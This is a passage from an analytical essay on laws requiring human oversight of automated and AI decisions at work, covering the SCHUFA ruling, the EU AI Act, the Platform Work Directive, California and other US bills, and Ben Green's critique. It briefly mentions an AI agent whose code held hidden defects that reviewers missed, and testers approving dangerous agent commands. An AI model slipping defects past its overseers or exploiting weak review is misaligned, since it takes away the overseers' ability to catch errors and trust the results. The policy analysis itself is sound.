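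The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court called OQ, after receiving SCHUFA's information. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms. It argued that the banks made the decisions, which would make its score decision support.

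The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, two arguments supported the ruling. The first was that the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The second was that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would then have had to ask the bank about a calculation it had not made, while SCHUFA, which had made it, would have had no duty under these rules to explain it.

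The ruling matters for workers because the court considered influence as well as authority. The score counted as the decision even though the bank's loan officer had the authority to decide.

It is hard to measure how strongly someone draws on a score, though. Suppose a loan officer refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If the officer would have refused 96 of them based on their files alone, the score changed only one decision. If the officer would have refused only 60, it changed 37. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so a court would need a comparison, such as a sample of files that officers judge without the score.

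The ruling gives lenders a reason to let loan officers depart from the score, because doing so makes it easier to argue that the score does not settle the outcome. But a lender could rely on one of the exceptions, automate the decision openly and keep a few staff to handle complaints. That could comply with Article 22 while leaving most loan officers with no decisions to make.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

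The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Its main rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to hire and manage workers and many that lenders use to judge creditworthiness. The provider (usually the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*).

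The article lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Earlier cases show why each can be difficult:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | A case where this was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | Allegheny County deliberately told its call screeners little about how their tool worked |
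| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Most people who missed an agent's hidden defects were confident in the code |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Radiologists treated CheXpert's predictions as independent evidence |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | naviHealth's case managers risked dismissal for missing a target |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Some Autopilot drivers got control back less than a second before an impact |

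Clause (b) is probably the weakest. A provider could try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, but an overseer who knows about automation bias may still fail to resist it. Clause (d) is more useful because overseers can cite it when a system gives them no way to reject a recommendation.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police work, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

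Article 14 concerns the system's design, while Article 26 covers the organisation that uses it. According to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can still organise its own resources, so it can decide how many cases each person handles. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the wording published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 26 does not require employers to ask for workers' agreement.

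Neither article expressly protects an overseer whom a manager punishes for overriding the system too often. A worker could argue that someone who risks dismissal for using their authority doesn't really have it, but any protection would depend on that argument succeeding.

The Act also leaves out many decisions. The only insurance uses on its high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so the model that writes the insurer's letter about the kitchen is probably not high-risk. But a system that rates how well the handler processes those letters probably is, because the list includes monitoring and evaluating workers.

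None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The first were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*.

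### Protection for people who override

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), has stronger rules for a narrower group. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. Their software may assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts.

Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these systems. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this work. A case manager at naviHealth would have had a much better defence under a rule like this.

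The same article requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. It does not set a minimum time for the decision, so a platform could still give one employee hundreds of suspensions to sign in an afternoon. But Article 11 makes careless signing riskier, because the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

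Platforms that wrongly suspend people must correct the decision within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. This period seems to run from the original decision, while the deadline for replying to a request for review runs from the request. A worker who asks for a review on day 10 could therefore receive a timely reply on day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

Algorithms may often deactivate workers by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (cited in Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

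The directive also gives workers some say. Under Article 13, platforms must consult workers' representatives on decisions that are likely to introduce these systems or change them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays the expert's reasonable costs. Consultation does not let the representatives veto a decision. The right also covers only workers who count as employees, so self-employed drivers get the human decision on suspensions but not the consultation.

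A directive binds governments, and each member state has to write it into national law before workers can generally use it against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which is based on Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive.

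The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had asked the government in September for a bill.

The GDPR and existing employment laws still give drivers in the other 23 countries some protection. In August 2026, before the deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

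### Human review in American bills

The United States has no general equivalent of these European laws. State legislators have instead introduced many separate bills, mostly for healthcare, education, the public sector, journalism, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, an overview for the Social Science Research Council, sorts the provisions into four types:

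| Type | What the worker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Takes some part in the decision | A 2025 Virginia law requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions |
| Worker-in-command | Can reject, change or override the output | The proposed federal Right to Override Act would cover healthcare workers |
| Weight for the worker's evaluation | Investigates independently | A 2026 Washington bill, SB 5956, covers school discipline |
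| Protected tasks | Does the task personally | A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3702, would reserve triage and nursing assessments for people |

Simple review can benefit the employer more than the worker. Under some bills, a company that has a person review a healthcare document doesn't have to disclose that AI produced it. Even a quick glance could then serve as what Khan calls "an escape clause".

This is part of Khan's argument that human-in-the-loop laws can co-opt workers. A company can reassure the public that a person is involved while reducing that person's job to watching an automated process. The worker may lose skill, authority and eventually pay, and still take the blame when something goes wrong. Khan supports the stronger provisions but thinks companies could comply with them in name only.

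Some bills deal directly with pressure and blame. California's AB 2575 would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another California bill, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance metrics that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations. Such a ban would address targets like naviHealth's, and without it employers could more easily undermine the right to override.

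A strong right to override can also have drawbacks, as it did in de Winter's estimates for emergency steering. If an AI system becomes better at triage than nurses are, a law that reserves triage for nurses will protect their jobs and skills but give patients somewhat worse care than they could have had. Khan presents the interests of workers and the public as largely the same. They often are, as with hasty denials of care, but they would conflict in the triage example.

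### California's insurance law and its bills on managers

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and requires that person to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law also prohibits an insurer's AI tool from basing its output solely on data about groups of patients.

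Cigna's doctors could hardly have met that requirement by signing denials in batches. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not ban productivity targets, so an insurer could require doctors to open every file and still give them too little time to read it. The law also probably would not have helped naviHealth's patients, because federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage plans.

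California's SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and required them to tell workers about such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that the notice requirement was too broad and would cover even harmless tools.

SB 947, a 2026 bill on the same subject, has a stricter rule for the human reviewer. As Khan described it in August, employers could use an algorithm's recommendation only to assist decisions such as hiring, firing and promotion, and the reviewer would have to gather independent evidence. If a warehouse system recommended firing a worker for picking too few items, a manager who only reread the system's figures would not comply. The manager would have to look at other evidence, such as the worker's record, which might show that the scanner had been broken for a week.

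### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a public policy scholar, questioned the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three common forms: restricting decisions made solely by machines, emphasising that officials can depart from the machine's advice, and requiring officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

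Green argues from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what all three require of them. People follow bad advice, reject good advice and introduce their own biases, and he found little evidence that explanations or training fix this. The policies therefore fail to protect the public. They also make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

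A Polish example supports him. From 2014 to 2019, public employment offices used an algorithm to categorise job seekers. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisations often prevented them from doing so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Anthropic's testers also provided weak oversight, approving most of the dangerous commands they saw.

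But Green's claim about what people can do is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny's call screeners caught many wrong scores, and the Swedish radiologists declined to recall most of the women in the highest-risk group. Both groups of workers had information beyond the score and enough time to use it. Laws can require that decision-makers have both, although few of the laws above require enough time.

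His point about legitimacy is harder to answer because it holds even if the overseers do their job well. Allegheny County could cite the smaller racial gap in its staff's decisions as a reason to keep the tool, but that result also shows that staff had to correct for the tool's effects.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the justification and approve or reject it through a democratic process. This puts the burden on the agency instead of the official who uses the algorithm. However, it would slow adoption, and private employers have no electorate to give approval.

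### Ways to repair the rules

European regulators have accepted part of Green's criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) wrote in a checklist that oversight should not substitute for fixing a flawed system. It added that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, organisations should not use it until they have dealt with the risks.

This is sensible for malfunctions, but frequent overrides can also be a sign of good professional judgement. The Allegheny caseworker wanted to screen out a report because the child was already in custody, a fact the score did not reflect. An agency that treated every override as a defect might discourage staff from overriding scores.

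The AI Act also combines human oversight with other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Levitina (2024) proposes going further by governing the person and the algorithm as one decision-making system, with standards for both. A regulator would then examine the decisions they produce together, as researchers did when they tested the radiologists.

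Another reply is to ask people to make fewer decisions. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of researchers, officials and AI companies recommended combining approval, monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems. How closely a person checks an action would depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible it is.

Suppose the insurer sends 400 letters a day. A handler who must approve them all in eight hours has 72 seconds for each. The insurer could instead require approval only for the 30 letters that refuse a claim completely, hold partial refusals for thirty minutes while the handler monitors them, and have the handler check a batch of the remaining letters in the evening. Spending ten minutes on each full refusal would take five hours, leaving three for everything else.

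This arrangement uses the handler's attention much better. But the handler no longer has a say over most letters before they go out, and some letters that looked harmless will contain mistakes. The Singapore group would give an AI agent more freedom once it has proved reliable. The insurer would need to measure that reliability by checking a sample of letters, not by counting approvals. The recommendations leave these choices to the companies that develop and deploy the agents, so workers might have no part in them.

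### Shared control and the five parts of agency

None of the laws examined here recognises shared control as a separate arrangement. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes human-on-the-loop oversight and a broader "human-in-command" model, in which people decide whether to use a system at all but need not monitor what it does. Neither model covers a person and a machine producing one result together.

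Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override the system's output, but when a robot arm blends the worker's commands with the software's, the software's output is only part of the movement. At a setting of 0.75, a worker might be able to stop the arm but not steer it away from the wrong box, and a regulator could still accept the stop button as adequate oversight.

Joint work also makes responsibility harder to assign. If an agent rewrites a refusal while the handler is editing it, a rule requiring a human decision-maker doesn't specify how much of the wording the handler must have considered. For now, the practical solution is probably to require a person to approve the finished letter, which makes the last step human-in-the-loop again.

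The laws also differ in which parts of a worker's agency they protect:

| Law | Authority | Influence | Skill | Say over the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Indirectly, through the affected person's rights | Partly, after the SCHUFA ruling | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Partly, through design, training and support | Training for oversight, not unaided practice | Notice only |
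| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for overseers | Yes, with protection from punishment | Training for oversight, not unaided practice | Consultation for employees' representatives |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, for clinicians | Partly, since they must consider the patient's record | Indirectly, by keeping clinicians in the decision | No |
| Illinois's SB 3702 (bill) | Yes, for nurses | Yes, on reserved tasks | Indirectly, by keeping nurses in practice | No |

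None of these laws directly protects the fifth part, the feeling of control. That may be for the best, since an employer could satisfy a rule protecting that feeling by making the screen more reassuring.

A union contract may give workers more say over the arrangement than these laws do. Khan points out that American unions are already negotiating provisions on human review, and she sees these agreements as templates for legislation. A contract can cover details that a general law leaves out, such as how many letters a handler must approve per hour.
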